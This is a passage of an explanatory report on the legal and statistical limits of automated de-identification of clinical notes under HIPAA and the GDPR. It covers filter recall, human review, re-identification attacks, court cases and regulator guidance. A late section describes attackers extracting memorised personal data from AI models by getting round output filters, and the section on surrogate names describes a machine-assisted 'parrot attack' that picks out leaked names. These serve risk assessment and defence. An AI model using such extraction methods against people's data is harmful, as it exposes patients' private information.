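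Rorris and colleagues built a more independent second layer, a guard that scans the finished text for phone numbers, addresses and other patterns. It flagged only 2 of the 271 leaks. Most of the rest were details such as hospital names and vague dates, which the guard does not scan for. It also missed three street addresses because of a faulty rule it shared with the main program. The researchers had withheld the main program's list of hospitals from the guard because "a second opinion drawn from the same knowledge is not a second opinion". That is right, but their result also shows that an independent layer does not catch errors outside its scope.

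Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), errors overlap more among accurate models and among those from the same developer. These were multiple-choice tests, so the numbers may not carry over to filters, but they give reason to doubt that two filters built on the same language model would fail independently.

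False alarms also add up across layers. If either of two filters can block a message and each has a 1% false positive rate, together they wrongly block up to 2% of harmless messages. In the earlier example of a million messages, that would nearly double the roughly 10,000 wrong flags.

### What human reviewers catch

Many operators rely on a human reviewer as the last safeguard. If reviewers look only at items the classifier has flagged, they can correct false alarms but never see the harmful items it missed. They can also lower recall. If a filter catches 95% of harmful items and reviewers wrongly clear 4% of those, the combined system catches 91.2%.

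People also tend to accept what a machine suggests, which is called automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels that an AI system had supposedly suggested. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. A review screen that requires one click to agree but a written explanation to disagree could therefore make reviewers miss more errors.

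*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared samples from the United States Military Academy and the general public on a task in which an AI system sometimes contradicted people's first answer. Participants changed their answer to follow wrong advice in 9.0% of cases in one sample and 3.9% in the other. The experiment could not test whether people notice a problem when the system raises no alarm, as happens when a classifier misses one.

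*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks from their own work, while many of the others used online workers with no stake in the result. Trained moderators may therefore do considerably better than the participants in the best-known experiments, if they have time and a reason to care.

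Even careful experts who read everything miss some items. In *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data*, Hellemans, Stroobants and colleagues (2026) had two trained physician-researchers mark identifiers in 300 Belgian hospital notes. The physicians found 98.8% and 98.5% of the identifying text, measured against an answer key they had helped to write. The paper's best program found 98.9%.

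An operator that relies on human review should therefore measure it like any other layer. The operator can add items with known answers to the reviewers' queue and have people read a random sample of what the classifier let through.

### Groups that the average hides

An average recall can hide a group for whom the classifier works much less well. Zambare, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification*, trained programs to find American-style names, addresses and phone numbers in English hospital notes. BERT, a small language model, found 99% of them. When the researchers substituted identifiers typical of Mandarin, Spanish, Hindi, French or Bengali speakers, its recall fell to between 75% and 83%. Differences between men's and women's names were generally below five percentage points.

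Suppose that 5% of the hospital's patients have such identifiers and that recall for them is 80%. The hospital's overall recall would fall from 99% to about 98%, which few people would notice. But with ten identifiers per note, about 89% of those patients' notes would leak at least one identifier, compared with 9.6% of other patients' notes.

The substitutes came from a software library, so they may not match real patients closely. The gap was also easy to close. After training on identifiers of every type, BERT found more than 99% of them in each group. An operator with a duty of care would struggle to justify leaving such a gap open after learning of it.

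Finding the gap requires enough test items from each group, because the rule of three applies to each group separately. Each type of identifier also needs enough test items. *De-identification of child protection intake reports using relationship-based replacement (DI-REBAR)* reports recall of 92% to 100% for names, addresses and phone numbers but only about 61% for hospitals. There were only 52 hospital mentions, so the true recall for hospitals could be anywhere from about 48% to 74%.

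### Other places and later dates

The program that found 98.9% of identifying text in the Belgian hospital notes found only 87.0% in notes from a general practice. A language model that ran locally dropped from 84.2% to 60.8%. A second version of the main program, trained only on synthetic notes, did worse than the first on the hospital notes but better on the practice notes, where it found 90.3%. Hellemans and colleagues suggest that a program trained on one hospital's notes also learns that hospital's habits. Only one physician annotated the practice notes, so the annotations may account for some of the gap.

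The practice notes also contained more identifiers, about 40 each compared with 14 in the hospital notes. If recall for whole identifiers matched recall for identifying text, about 15% of the hospital notes and nearly all of the practice notes would leak at least one identifier. This estimate is rough because the study counted characters rather than whole identifiers, but it shows that a modest drop in recall can make a usable tool unusable.

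Time has a similar effect, which engineers call drift. *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) followed a classifier of forum questions for 52 weeks without retraining. Its score on a standard measure of ranking, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, fell from about 0.76 to below 0.45. Retraining every quarter largely restored it. *DRIFT* (2026) tested detectors of web addresses generated by malicious software and found that misses rose sharply as the gap between training year and test year grew. People who write malicious software have a strong reason to change their methods, as do people who send unlawful content. Hospital notes probably change more slowly, but Hellemans and colleagues found that their hospital-trained program was sensitive to the dates in the notes, and each new year's notes contain dates it has not seen.

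Routine monitoring can be slow to detect changes that affect a classifier's accuracy. *Available Guardrails* (2026) examined a small shift in which the inputs looked the same but the right answers had changed, and 2,000 checks detected it only 11.3% of the time. The operator therefore needs to retest on freshly labelled items at fixed intervals, without waiting for an alarm, and keep the dated results, because a test from the year of purchase is weak evidence that the safeguard was adequate when it failed.

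## De-identifying health records under United States law

The Privacy Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) restricts what hospitals, insurers and their contractors can do with health information about identifiable people. The rule does not apply to de-identified information, so a hospital can give that to a research partner, sell it or post it online.

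Federal regulations allow a hospital to de-identify a record in either of two ways (45 CFR 164.514(b)). Under Safe Harbor, the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier and must have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone. Under Expert Determination, a qualified person finds that the risk of identification is "very small" and documents the methods and results. Whether the hospital can rely on a classifier that misses some names depends largely on which method it uses.

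### One missed name under Safe Harbor

The 18 kinds of identifier include names, phone numbers, email addresses, medical record numbers, licence plates, IP addresses, fingerprints and full-face photographs. The hospital must also delete places smaller than a state, although it may keep the first three digits of a ZIP code if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover. It may keep only the year of any date directly related to the patient, such as a birth or admission date. The last item on the list is any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code. The list applies to identifiers of the patient's relatives, employers and household members as well as the patient's own.

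The rule requires that these identifiers "are removed" and makes no allowance for a tool's error rate. If a program processes 10,000 discharge summaries and leaves one patient's surname in one of them, that summary has not met Safe Harbor, however good the program is. The most natural reading confines the failure to that patient's record, because the rule refers to the identifiers "of the individual". But this doesn't help the hospital much, because it doesn't know which summary still contains a surname.

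The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which enforces the rule, softened this requirement slightly in 2012. According to HHS's *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information*, a hospital must remove a listed identifier from free text "if it is recognizable as an identifier". For example, a hospital may leave the words "Newark, NJ" in an intake note that contains nothing else, because they might refer to the patient's home, a previous doctor or the site of a car accident.

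A hospital would probably struggle to argue that this also covers whatever its software failed to recognise. Even a human reader could not tell what "Newark, NJ" meant, but anyone can see that "Mrs Lopez" is a name.

The HHS guidance also affects which misses count. Hospitals do not have to remove the names of doctors and other staff, but many research datasets mark these names as identifiers, so a program's published recall may include identifiers that Safe Harbor does not require hospitals to remove. But HHS treats leaving in a patient's initials or the last four digits of a Social Security number as a failure, so a partly redacted name still counts as a miss.

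It is less clear whether Safe Harbor covers the hospital's name. Palacios and colleagues argue that local details such as "TCH", for Texas Children's Hospital, fall under its catch-all for unique characteristics. That is debatable, since thousands of patients share a hospital. They argue more convincingly that a named specialist facility, a rare diagnosis and a date of service can together identify a child even after a program has removed all the standard identifiers.

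The second condition, actual knowledge, means "clear and direct knowledge" that the remaining information could identify someone. HHS gives the example of a record listing a patient's occupation as former president of the state university. Merely knowing that researchers have re-identified other datasets does not count.

If a hospital's own tests find that its program misses 5% of names, the hospital knows that names remain but not whose they are. Lawyers could argue about whether that is clear and direct knowledge, but the remaining names break Safe Harbor's removal condition whether or not the hospital knows about them. A hospital therefore gains nothing under Safe Harbor by not testing.

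Safe Harbor is straightforward to apply to a database table with labelled columns, since the hospital can delete the name column. For a large collection of notes, Safe Harbor is close to a duty of result, and no classifier in the tests described so far would reliably meet it. Even at 99.9% recall, a classifier would miss at least one identifier in about one note in 20 if each note held 50.

For research, public health and health care operations, a hospital can fall back on sharing a limited data set. It must still exclude names, phone numbers and most other direct identifiers, but it may keep dates, towns and ZIP codes if the recipient signs an agreement that includes a promise not to identify or contact anyone. The classifier then has much less to remove. In the Houston cancer notes, for example, 72.1% of the marked identifiers were dates. But the limited data set rules do not excuse missed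 names, and the data remain protected health information.

### How an expert can count misses

Under Expert Determination, an expert assesses how likely it is that someone could identify a patient from the remaining information, rather than whether a name remains. The expert must consider the "anticipated recipient" and whatever other information is reasonably available. If a surname survives in one note, the expert can estimate how much it adds to the residual risk.

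HHS sets no numerical limit on re-identification risk because, it says, the risk depends on who receives the data, so a level that is right for a dataset in one setting may be wrong in another. Experts do not need a particular degree or method, but they must document their methods and results, which HHS's Office for Civil Rights can ask to see.

In its guidance, HHS acknowledges that properly de-identified data still carry some risk, which is very small but "not zero". The usefulness of the data has no bearing on whether the standard is met, so a hospital can't defend a classifier's high miss rate by showing that a lower threshold would have deleted too many drug names. Learned Hand's formula would allow that argument, but "very small" is an upper limit on risk. A hospital that can't meet that limit while keeping its notes usable has to find another legal basis for sharing them.

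For a missed name to harm a patient, several things have to happen. The program must miss the name, a reader must notice that it is real, and the reader must connect it to a particular person. So, for names,

share of names exposed = share missed × share of missed names that a reader can pick out.

If the program misses 5% of names and a reader can pick out one in ten of those it missed, the reader finds 0.5% of all the names. In a collection with 10,000 mentions of patients' names, 500 would remain and the reader would find 50. An expert may be able to reduce the estimate further, since a common name may not be enough to identify anyone.

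Scaiano, Middleton and colleagues (2016), in *A unified framework for evaluating the risk of re-identification of text de-identification tools*, did a fuller version of this analysis with notes from the University of Michigan. They handled direct identifiers, such as names, separately from details that identify people only in combination, and estimated the probability of re-identification at below 1% for both. Ordinary recall would not have given them this estimate, because it weights a missed phone number and a missed month equally.

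An expert's finding can also go out of date. The rule sets no expiry date, but HHS notes that some experts certify data for a limited period because computing power and the supply of outside information change. Data that the hospital has already shared do not automatically stop being de-identified when the period ends, but an expert should review the finding before the next release. If the hospital uses a classifier, drift in its performance is another reason for that review.

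### The 0.09 threshold

HHS gives no number, so experts often borrow one. The best known is 0.09, which the European Medicines Agency and Health Canada both recommend as the maximum probability of identifying a trial participant in the clinical reports they publish from drug companies.

The figure 0.09 is roughly 1/11. Statistical agencies have long avoided publishing table cells that describe only a few people, and the US agency that runs Medicare uses a minimum of 11. If at least 11 people share every visible characteristic of a record, someone guessing which of them it describes has at most a 1 in 11 chance of being right. This is a form of *k*-anonymity, in which each record must match at least *k* people. The Department of Health and Human Services discusses the method but declines to set a value of *k*, so 0.09 has no official status under HIPAA.

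The 0.09 threshold applies to the chance that someone correctly links a record to a person, not to the share of names a program misses, so 91% recall doesn't by itself mean that a program passes. Suppose each record contains one name and the program misses 9% of them. If the missed names are visible and distinctive, the chance that the people in those records will be identified is close to 100%. For public releases, the usual practice is to apply the threshold to the most exposed record, so this dataset would fail badly. A program with 91% recall might still pass if readers couldn't tell the surviving names from fake ones.

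It is also not obvious that 0.09 is "very small". HHS cites an estimate that about 0.04% of Americans have a unique combination of year of birth, gender and three-digit ZIP code, which is roughly what Safe Harbor leaves in place. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because 0.04% is a share of people and 0.09 is a probability for a single record. Still, an expert who used 0.09 for names should expect to be asked why a one in 11 chance of exposing someone's medical history is very small. The threshold makes more sense for combinations of age, sex and place, which were its original purpose.

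### Hiding the names that slip through

Most programs replace each name they find with a black box or a tag such as "[NAME]". Any name they miss then stands out because it is the only one left. A program can instead replace each detected name with a realistic invented one. If "Maria Lopez" becomes "Joan Whitfield", a reader who sees "Peter Novak" in the next paragraph cannot tell whether that name is real.

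Carrell and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Hiding in plain sight*. They ran 31 cancer notes and 50 family practice notes through an automated program, replaced the identifiers it found with surrogates, and had two trained chart reviewers and an informatics specialist look for the real identifiers that remained. The reviewers missed about 90% of them. The one-in-ten figure in the example above comes from this result. The study was a small pilot, as the researchers acknowledged.

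Later tests were less favourable. In 2020 the same research group had four readers, two of them from the institutions that wrote the notes, search aggressively for leaked identifiers in 200 documents. They found 26.8% of the leaked identifiers on average, and 23% of the leaked patient names.

In a 2019 experiment, the group had tried a cleverer method, which they called a parrot attack. The attacker received 800 notes that a hospital's program had processed, marked everything that looked like an identifier in half of them, and trained a new program on those markings. The new program learned to imitate the hospital's, including the kinds of identifiers it missed. The attacker then ran it on the other half and treated any apparent identifier it failed to mark as a probable leak. This exposed 211 of 310 real leaks, or 68%.

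The table applies these detection rates to a program that misses 5% of names. The last column assumes that each patient's name appears ten times and that misses and detections are independent.

| Who is looking | Share of leaks found | Share of all names exposed | Patients with at least one exposed name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers in the 2013 pilot | 10% | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| Aggressive readers, patient names, 2020 | 23% | 1.2% | 10.9% |
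| Machine-assisted attacker, 2019 | 68% | 3.4% | 29.2% |

The same notes and the same recall therefore give a risk below 0.09 with one reader and well above it with another. An expert who used the 2013 figure today, when anyone can train or prompt a language model, would need a reason to think that the recipient won't try to re-identify patients. A contract that forbids it is one such reason, and HHS allows experts to consider data use agreements.

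The table also overstates attackers' success. The machine-assisted attacker wrongly picked out 191 surrogates along with the 211 real leaks, so it was right only about half the time. Of the patient names the 2020 readers picked, 57% were real. Someone who wanted to embarrass a particular patient could not be sure from the notes alone that they had the right name. But an attacker with a voter list could check each candidate's age and county and rule out most of the invented people.

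Surrogate names do not help a hospital meet Safe Harbor, because a real name surrounded by fake ones is still in the record. They are useful only under Expert Determination, where the legal test is about risk. A hospital should therefore choose between the two routes before it chooses software.

### From shared tasks to language models

For years, researchers compared de-identification programs through shared tasks, in which many teams run their software on the same notes. i2b2, a research centre for medical informatics, held the first in 2006 on hospital discharge summaries. Its 2014 task used records that followed patients over time. Three of the ten teams had F1 scores above 0.90, and the best programs combined statistical models with hand-written rules. The organisers concluded that de-identification was not yet solved.

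A 2016 successor used 1,000 psychiatric intake records and included a more realistic trial. Teams first ran their existing programs on the new notes unchanged, as a hospital does when it buys and installs a finished program, and the best scored 0.799. When teams had two months to train on similar notes, the best scored 0.914.

Language models need less of this preparation, since the hospital can describe its local identifiers in the instructions. Palacios and colleagues examined 211 identifiers that one model had missed and found that 61 were local, such as the hospital's abbreviation or the names of its buildings. Naming the main types in the instructions recovered 48 of them but lowered precision. Adding examples of what to leave alone restored some of that precision, for a final recall of 96.9% and precision of 82.9%. However, one of the eight models lost 14 percentage points of recall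 when it received the list of local identifiers.

The scores for separate categories matter more for the law than the totals. Because most identifiers in these notes were dates, a program that found every date and missed a tenth of everything else would still have 97.2% recall. The model with the best overall balance found 92.8% of names before it received the local list and 97.1% afterwards. Even the best models found only 50% to 78% of the miscellaneous identifying numbers, such as pager codes, when given only the standard HIPAA categories. Safe Harbor doesn't cover all of these identifiers, since some belong to staff. But it requires the names it does cover to be removed, and finding 97.1% of names falls far short of that.

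Hellemans and colleagues got better results on names. Their program, trained on the Belgian hospital's own notes, found every patient name and address in the test set. It found only 72.7% of the text describing people's professions, and OpenAI's general-purpose detector found none of it. The test set had only 31 mentions of a profession, so the exact figure means little, but the two human annotators also did poorly, at 73.8% and 47.8%. HHS's list doesn't name profession, but HHS uses an occupation as its example of a detail that can identify a patient. The programs are therefore weakest on a kind of information that can defeat Safe Harbor even when every name has been removed.

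Asking a language model to check its own work does not seem to help much. In Burkin's tests, a model that reviewed its own findings discarded a quarter of the genuine identifiers. Palacios and colleagues tried 14 arrangements that used several passes or several models, including one in which one model redacted and another audited it. None had a better F1 score than a single pass with good instructions.

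Burkin's results on discharge summaries also show how much a score can depend on the test's design. His most thorough combination of tools found 95.3% of identifiers, 21.5 percentage points more than an established detector. Almost all of that difference came from computer-generated names that the dataset had not labelled by type. Both programs found more than 99% of the identifiers that did have type labels.

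Language models can also lose or alter clinical information, which recall and precision don't measure. In the Houston study, the models had to reproduce the whole note with the identifiers replaced, and one of the smaller models cut its output short. A model that rewrites a note could also change a dose or drop a diagnosis. *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (2025) surveys language-model de-identification with this loss of clinical information in mind. The loss matters a great deal to the researchers who receive the notes, even though it doesn't affect whether the notes are de-identified.

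### Identifying people from what is left

A program with perfect recall on the 18 identifiers could still leave patients identifiable. According to HHS, an attacker needs three things to identify a patient: a record that stands out, an outside source that contains names, and a way to connect the two.

News reports can serve as the outside source. Latanya Sweeney, a privacy researcher at Harvard, compared newspaper stories about hospital patients with Washington State discharge data that listed the hospital, diagnosis and attending physician but no names or addresses. According to Palacios and colleagues, she uniquely matched 35 of the 81 patients named in the stories, or 43%. That figure is not an estimate for ordinary patients in de-identified data, because the state's file had more detail than Safe Harbor permits and these patients' accidents had made the news. But clinical notes contain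 many such events, and no list of identifiers includes a description like "fell from a grain silo".

Expert approval does not rule out this kind of attack. In *Saying it's Anonymous Doesn't Make It So*, Sweeney, von Loewenfeldt and Perry tested four protocols that privacy experts had proposed for releasing law school data, one of which relied on Safe Harbor, and put names to records under all four. *Re-Identifications of Law School Data* (2017), a summary of the study, adds that the protocols left Black and Hispanic test takers significantly more identifiable than white ones, and that a California court refused to order the data's release. Safe Harbor was written for medical records, so its failure on law school data is weaker evidence about hospitals, but the study does show that experts can propose protections that fail against attacks they did not anticipate.

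Language models make it easier to re-identify patients. Morris, Campion and colleagues (2024), in *DIRI*, used one to work out which patient each redacted note from Weill Cornell Medicine in New York described. Even after the best of three programs had masked every identifier it found, the model identified the patient in 9% of notes. An outsider would need a list of candidate patients and some medical facts about each. Most recipients don't have this information, but an insurer or a large technology company might.

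Courts have not agreed on how skilled an attacker to assume. In 2006 the Illinois Supreme Court ordered the state to give a newspaper cancer registry data showing the type of cancer, ZIP code and date of diagnosis. Sweeney had shown that she could identify patients from the data, but the court reasoned that the public lacked her expertise. The case concerned state records law, not HIPAA. Its reasoning is weaker now that software supplies much of that expertise.

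### *Dinerstein v. Google*

Matt Dinerstein was an inpatient at the University of Chicago's hospital in June 2015. The university later gave Google the records of every adult it had treated between January 2010 and June 2016, so the two could develop software to predict medical events. The records kept the dates of service and included redacted free-text notes.

Dinerstein sued both organisations on behalf of all the patients. He claimed that the redaction was inadequate, that nobody had independently checked it, and that Google could match the dates with location data from people's phones. He did not claim that Google had identified anyone.

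Judge Rebecca Pallmeyer of the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois dismissed *Dinerstein v. Google* in 2020 without finding that the university had complied with HIPAA. The records did not qualify for Safe Harbor because they still contained dates. The transfer appeared permissible as a limited data set, since Dinerstein never alleged that the notes still contained names or other excluded identifiers. But she thought he had plausibly alleged an unauthorised sale of health information, because the university received a licence to use Google's trained models in return.

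HIPAA gives patients no right to sue, so Dinerstein relied on the hospital's admission form, which promised compliance with federal law. Judge Pallmeyer accepted that patients could enforce such a promise as a contract, but Dinerstein's claim failed for lack of damages. She held that the form's strongest-sounding promise, that "all efforts" would go into protecting patients' privacy, was too vague to enforce.

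On 11 July 2023, the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, held that Dinerstein had no standing because he had not shown the kind of concrete harm required to sue in federal court. According to Morgan Lewis' *Privacy Class Action Against Google, University of Chicago Medical Center Rejected* (2023), the judges observed that he alleged at most that some identifying information "may have evaded redaction". They changed the judgment to a dismissal for lack of jurisdiction, according to the docket on PacerMonitor.

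That change limits what hospitals can take from the case. A court without jurisdiction does not decide whether the redaction was good enough, and no judge ever saw evidence about the software's recall. Morgan Lewis, a law firm, called the decision a major win for compliance officers and inferred that a data holder is liable only for bad intent or an actual bad act. That inference goes too far, because the decision was about who may sue in federal court over a hypothetical leak. A patient who could show that their name remained in a shared note would have a much stronger claim to standing.

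That is difficult for patients to find out. Dinerstein could not search the notes for his own name, because only the university and Google had them. People affected by a classifier's misses cannot see them until someone misuses the data or an insider speaks up. In the Bulgarian tax case, by contrast, the agency had to prove that its safeguards were appropriate.

The Office for Civil Rights and state attorneys general can also enforce HIPAA, and neither has to show that a patient lost money. If a hospital relied on Expert Determination, the Office can ask for the expert's analysis. If the hospital ran its notes through a program but kept no record of how many names the program missed, or of why the remaining risk was very small, it would fail the documentation requirement even if nobody ever found a name in the notes.

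## Making personal data anonymous under European law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, covers personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. It does not cover anonymous data, so a hospital whose patient notes are anonymous can publish or sell them without a legal basis, without telling the patients and without securing the files. If someone can be identified from the notes after all, the hospital may have broken several of the GDPR's rules.

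Much de-identification produces pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names but someone with additional information, such as a list matching codes to patients, can still work out who is who. The GDPR has no equivalent of Safe Harbor's 18 identifiers, so a hospital can't make notes anonymous just by deleting the items on a list. The closest American comparison is Expert Determination, which requires the risk of identification to be "very small".

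### The test in Recital 26

Recital 26 is one of the introductory paragraphs that courts use to interpret the GDPR. Under it, a person is identifiable if the controller or anyone else could identify them, directly or indirectly, by means "reasonably likely to be used". Whether a means is reasonably likely to be used depends on objective factors such as the cost of identifying the person and the time it would take, given the technology available and how it is developing.

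As under HIPAA, finding every name is not enough if the remaining details together point to one person.

In 2014 the Article 29 Working Party, the group of national regulators that preceded the European Data Protection Board, named three risks that anonymous data should withstand. A table of patients without names can illustrate all three. Singling out means isolating one person's record, for instance because only one row describes a woman born in 1931 with a certain blood disorder. Linking means connecting two records about the same person or group, such as a row in this table and a row in a pharmacy's files. Inference means deducing an attribute with high probability. If every man of a certain age from one town in the table has diabetes, a reader can deduce that a neighbour who fits that description probably has it too, without knowing which row is his.

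Data that fail the test for one of these risks may still be anonymous. According to *Délibération SAN-2024-013 du 5 septembre 2024* (2024), a decision by France's data protection authority, CNIL, the controller must then show that the risk of re-identification by reasonable means is negligible.

Lawyers have disagreed about how small that risk must be. Many read the 2014 opinion as demanding something close to zero. Cegedim Santé, the company in the French case, argued that it only had to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, given how sensitive the data were and why it was using them. There has also been a dispute about whose ability to re-identify people counts. A hospital that keeps its original records can always re-identify its own notes, but it is not obvious that this makes the notes personal data for a researcher who will never see the originals.

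### *EDPS v SRB*

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) addressed the researcher's side of that question on 4 September 2025, in a case that followed the failure of Banco Popular in 2017. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had invited the bank's former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It replaced each author's identity with a code and passed some of the comments to Deloitte, which it had hired to carry out a valuation. Stalla-Bourdillon explains in *Between nuance and caution* that the SRB had also filtered and grouped the comments, and that Deloitte had no access to the registration data linking codes to people.

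Some of the authors complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, that nobody had told them about Deloitte. The EDPS agreed. In its oral pleading, EDPS (2025) stressed that the law counts means of identification that might be used by the controller "or by another person", and the SRB could match the codes to people.

The Court did not accept that this made the comments personal data for everyone. According to the CJEU's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), pseudonymisation can, depending on the circumstances, prevent a recipient from identifying anyone, and the data are then not personal for that recipient. The Court reasoned that the recital's wording "would be deprived of any practical effect" if pseudonymised data were always personal data for everyone, as quoted in Data Protection Report's *Pseudonymised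 data could fall outside data protection law* (2025).

The SRB still lost on the duty to inform. That duty arises when the controller collects the data, so the Court assessed it from the SRB's point of view. The SRB should therefore have told the authors about Deloitte, whether or not Deloitte could identify them. The Court sent the case back to the lower court without finding that Deloitte's copy was anonymous.

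Under the ruling, if a hospital sends coded notes to an independent research institute, the notes may be anonymous for the institute but remain personal data for the hospital, which must still tell patients who receives them. The notes can be anonymous for the institute only if it lacks the means to identify patients. If the hospital's software has left a distinctive surname in a note, the institute can read it and may be able to identify the patient.

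### Draft guidelines and the missed name

The regulators' fullest response is the European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), adopted in draft on 7 July 2026 to update the 2014 opinion. The details may change following the consultation, which ran until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026).

The EDPB follows the Court on the size of the risk. The likelihood of identification can be above zero but must be "insignificant" in reality, for example because identifying someone would take a disproportionate amount of time, money and labour. That is more lenient than near-zero risk if taken literally, but it doesn't let a controller accept more risk because its research is valuable.

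The board also accepts that the same data can be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another. But a contractor that processes data on a hospital's behalf has to assess them from the hospital's perspective, so outsourcing does not change whether the data are personal. If a recipient is reasonably likely to pass the data to someone who can identify people, the data are personal for the recipient too. The assessment may also have to consider the abilities of people such as rogue employees, investigative journalists and criminals, and the board warns against assuming that nobody would be motivated to try. A contract that forbids re-identification can support technical measures but does not count as a legal prohibition, so it probably carries less weight than an American expert could give it. The board expects AI agents to make re-identification cheaper.

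Three criteria replace the three risks: No Record Isolation, No Linkage and No Inference. Data are anonymous if they pass all three and need further analysis if they fail any. Clinical notes will nearly always fail the first, which requires that no record contain a unique combination of details, because two patients rarely have the same notes.

The board's passages on individual failures are the more difficult ones for anyone using a classifier. The board treats a dataset that includes someone's name as obviously personal data. It considers a dataset anonymous only if the risk is insignificant for every person in it, and a re-identification technique can succeed by working against just one person. If a controller keeps anonymous and personal records together without treating them separately, the whole dataset counts as personal.

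Suppose a hospital releases notes on 10,000 patients, and each patient has a one in 10,000 chance that the software left an identifying name in their notes. Many people would call that chance insignificant, but if the chances are independent, there is a 63% probability (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰) that the release contains at least one patient's name. The hospital could argue that the data were anonymous if the legal test is the risk to each patient, but they probably were not if the test is what the file actually contains. The board's remark about datasets with names in them favours the second reading, under which very few large collections of notes would be anonymous.

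Replacing detected names with invented ones might help. In one of the board's examples, someone infers the salaries of an organisation's employees but gets only one right and cannot tell which, so the inference does not identify anyone. A surname that the software missed could be protected in the same way if readers cannot distinguish it from the invented names around it. But the machine-assisted attack on surrogate names described earlier was right about half the time, and a regulator could easily find that this gives an attacker enough confidence to identify someone. The hospital would need to test its notes against a capable attacker before relying on this argument.

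### The attempt to change the definition

In November 2025, the European Commission tried to settle the question by proposing to add a paragraph to the GDPR's definition of personal data, as part of a package of reforms called the Digital Omnibus. Under the proposal, information would count as personal data for a specific entity if that entity could identify the person by the means it was likely to use.

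The EDPB and the EDPS objected that this did not accurately reflect *EDPS v SRB* and that guidelines would deal with the problem better, according to Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard adds that both bodies thought the change would narrow the definition of personal data further than the case law had and might encourage controllers to look for loopholes.

National governments were not persuaded either. The Council's Cypriot presidency removed the new definition in a compromise text of 20 February 2026, according to IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* (2026). A later draft of 21 May also left it out, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). In July, Marina Kaljurand, one of the lawmakers leading the European Parliament's work on the package,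 said it should not amend the definition (Tar, *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker*, 2026). An operator should therefore base its plans on the existing definition, as the Court interprets it.

### AI models and the filters around them

AI models can memorise parts of their training data, and users can sometimes extract them. A model trained on personal data may therefore contain personal data. The EDPB addressed this in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024.

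CNIL's *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026) summarises the opinion and turns it into a procedure. A model designed to provide information about people in its training data is always subject to the GDPR. Any other model trained on personal data is anonymous only if it is highly unlikely that someone could identify people in its training data from its parameters (the numbers that training produces) or extract their data by querying it. The likelihood of extraction by reasonable means must be insignificant.

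Developers often put a filter around a model to block or edit outputs containing personal data. In the CNIL's view, such a filter cannot make the model anonymous, because an assessment of the model has to account for someone accessing it directly. The filter can count when the developer assesses the whole system that users interact with. If the system's safeguards are robust enough to make the likelihood of extracting personal data insignificant, using the system may fall outside the GDPR. The model inside it would still contain personal data, and its supplier would still have duties under the regulation.

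The CNIL accepts this only if no user, even a malicious one, can reach or recover the model by reasonably likely means. The provider must always test the system with re-identification attacks, whereas for a model alone such tests are necessary only in most cases. It should also give users enough documentation to check its claim. The CNIL says the provider's analysis may have to consider ways of getting around output filters.

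As with other filters, the risk depends on how many times someone can try. Suppose that attack prompts make a model produce memorised personal data once in 1,000 queries, and that the filter catches 95% of those outputs. One query in 20,000 then succeeds, so an attacker who sends 100,000 queries can expect about five successes. If the provider limits each user to 1,000 queries, the chance of any success falls to about 5%, assuming that the queries are independent and the attacker can't open more accounts. The CNIL lists access restrictions among the useful safeguards.

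If someone later extracts personal data from the model, the provider must stop the exploitation, consider whether a data breach has occurred, and notify the CNIL within 72 hours if the breach is likely to put people at risk. In serious cases, the CNIL can require the provider to retrain or withdraw the model. The provider may escape liability if it carried out a sufficient, documented analysis and an unforeseeable advance in extraction techniques made the extraction possible. Failures within a filter's known 5% miss rate would be hard to excuse this way, since the provider could have foreseen them.

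The CNIL warns that its approach to systems does not apply to other kinds of anonymisation. For example, a hospital can't cite it to argue that a filter makes a file of patient notes anonymous. A filter would be of little use there anyway, because the recipient of a file has direct access to everything in it.

### Claims of anonymity that failed

Cegedim Santé sells software to doctors, and about 25,000 medical practices and 500 health centres in France used its products. A panel of doctors who used one of them, Crossway, agreed to share patient data in return for a discount. The company's clients used the data for health studies. The files contained no names. Each patient had a code that stayed the same across visits to the same doctor and was linked to details such as year of birth, sex, diagnoses, prescriptions and test results.

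Cegedim Santé maintained that the data were anonymous. The CNIL official handling the case used only Excel and the company's own list of codes to trace the care of a 12-year-old with a long-term illness from a few lines of the data. He did not find out the child's name, but the CNIL held that he did not need to, because the law covers data about any identifiable person, even if nobody has identified that person yet.

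The company lacked evidence about the risk. It had no analysis of the system that inspectors examined in March 2021. Its first analysis came in October 2023, after it had made the data less detailed, and combined only three facts about each patient: year of birth, sex and whether they had children. The company held many more, including approximate height and weight, medical history and consultations. An outside expert's report concluded that the data were anonymous, but it also covered only the later version and found a *k*-anonymity of 1, meaning that at least one record was unique.

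The expert had also estimated how likely the data were to leak to someone able to identify the patients. The CNIL replied that security had no bearing on whether the data were personal. The EDPB's draft does let a controller consider who could realistically gain access, although access controls alone cannot make data anonymous. A company in the same position today would have a somewhat better argument on this point, but it would still need an analysis that used all its data.

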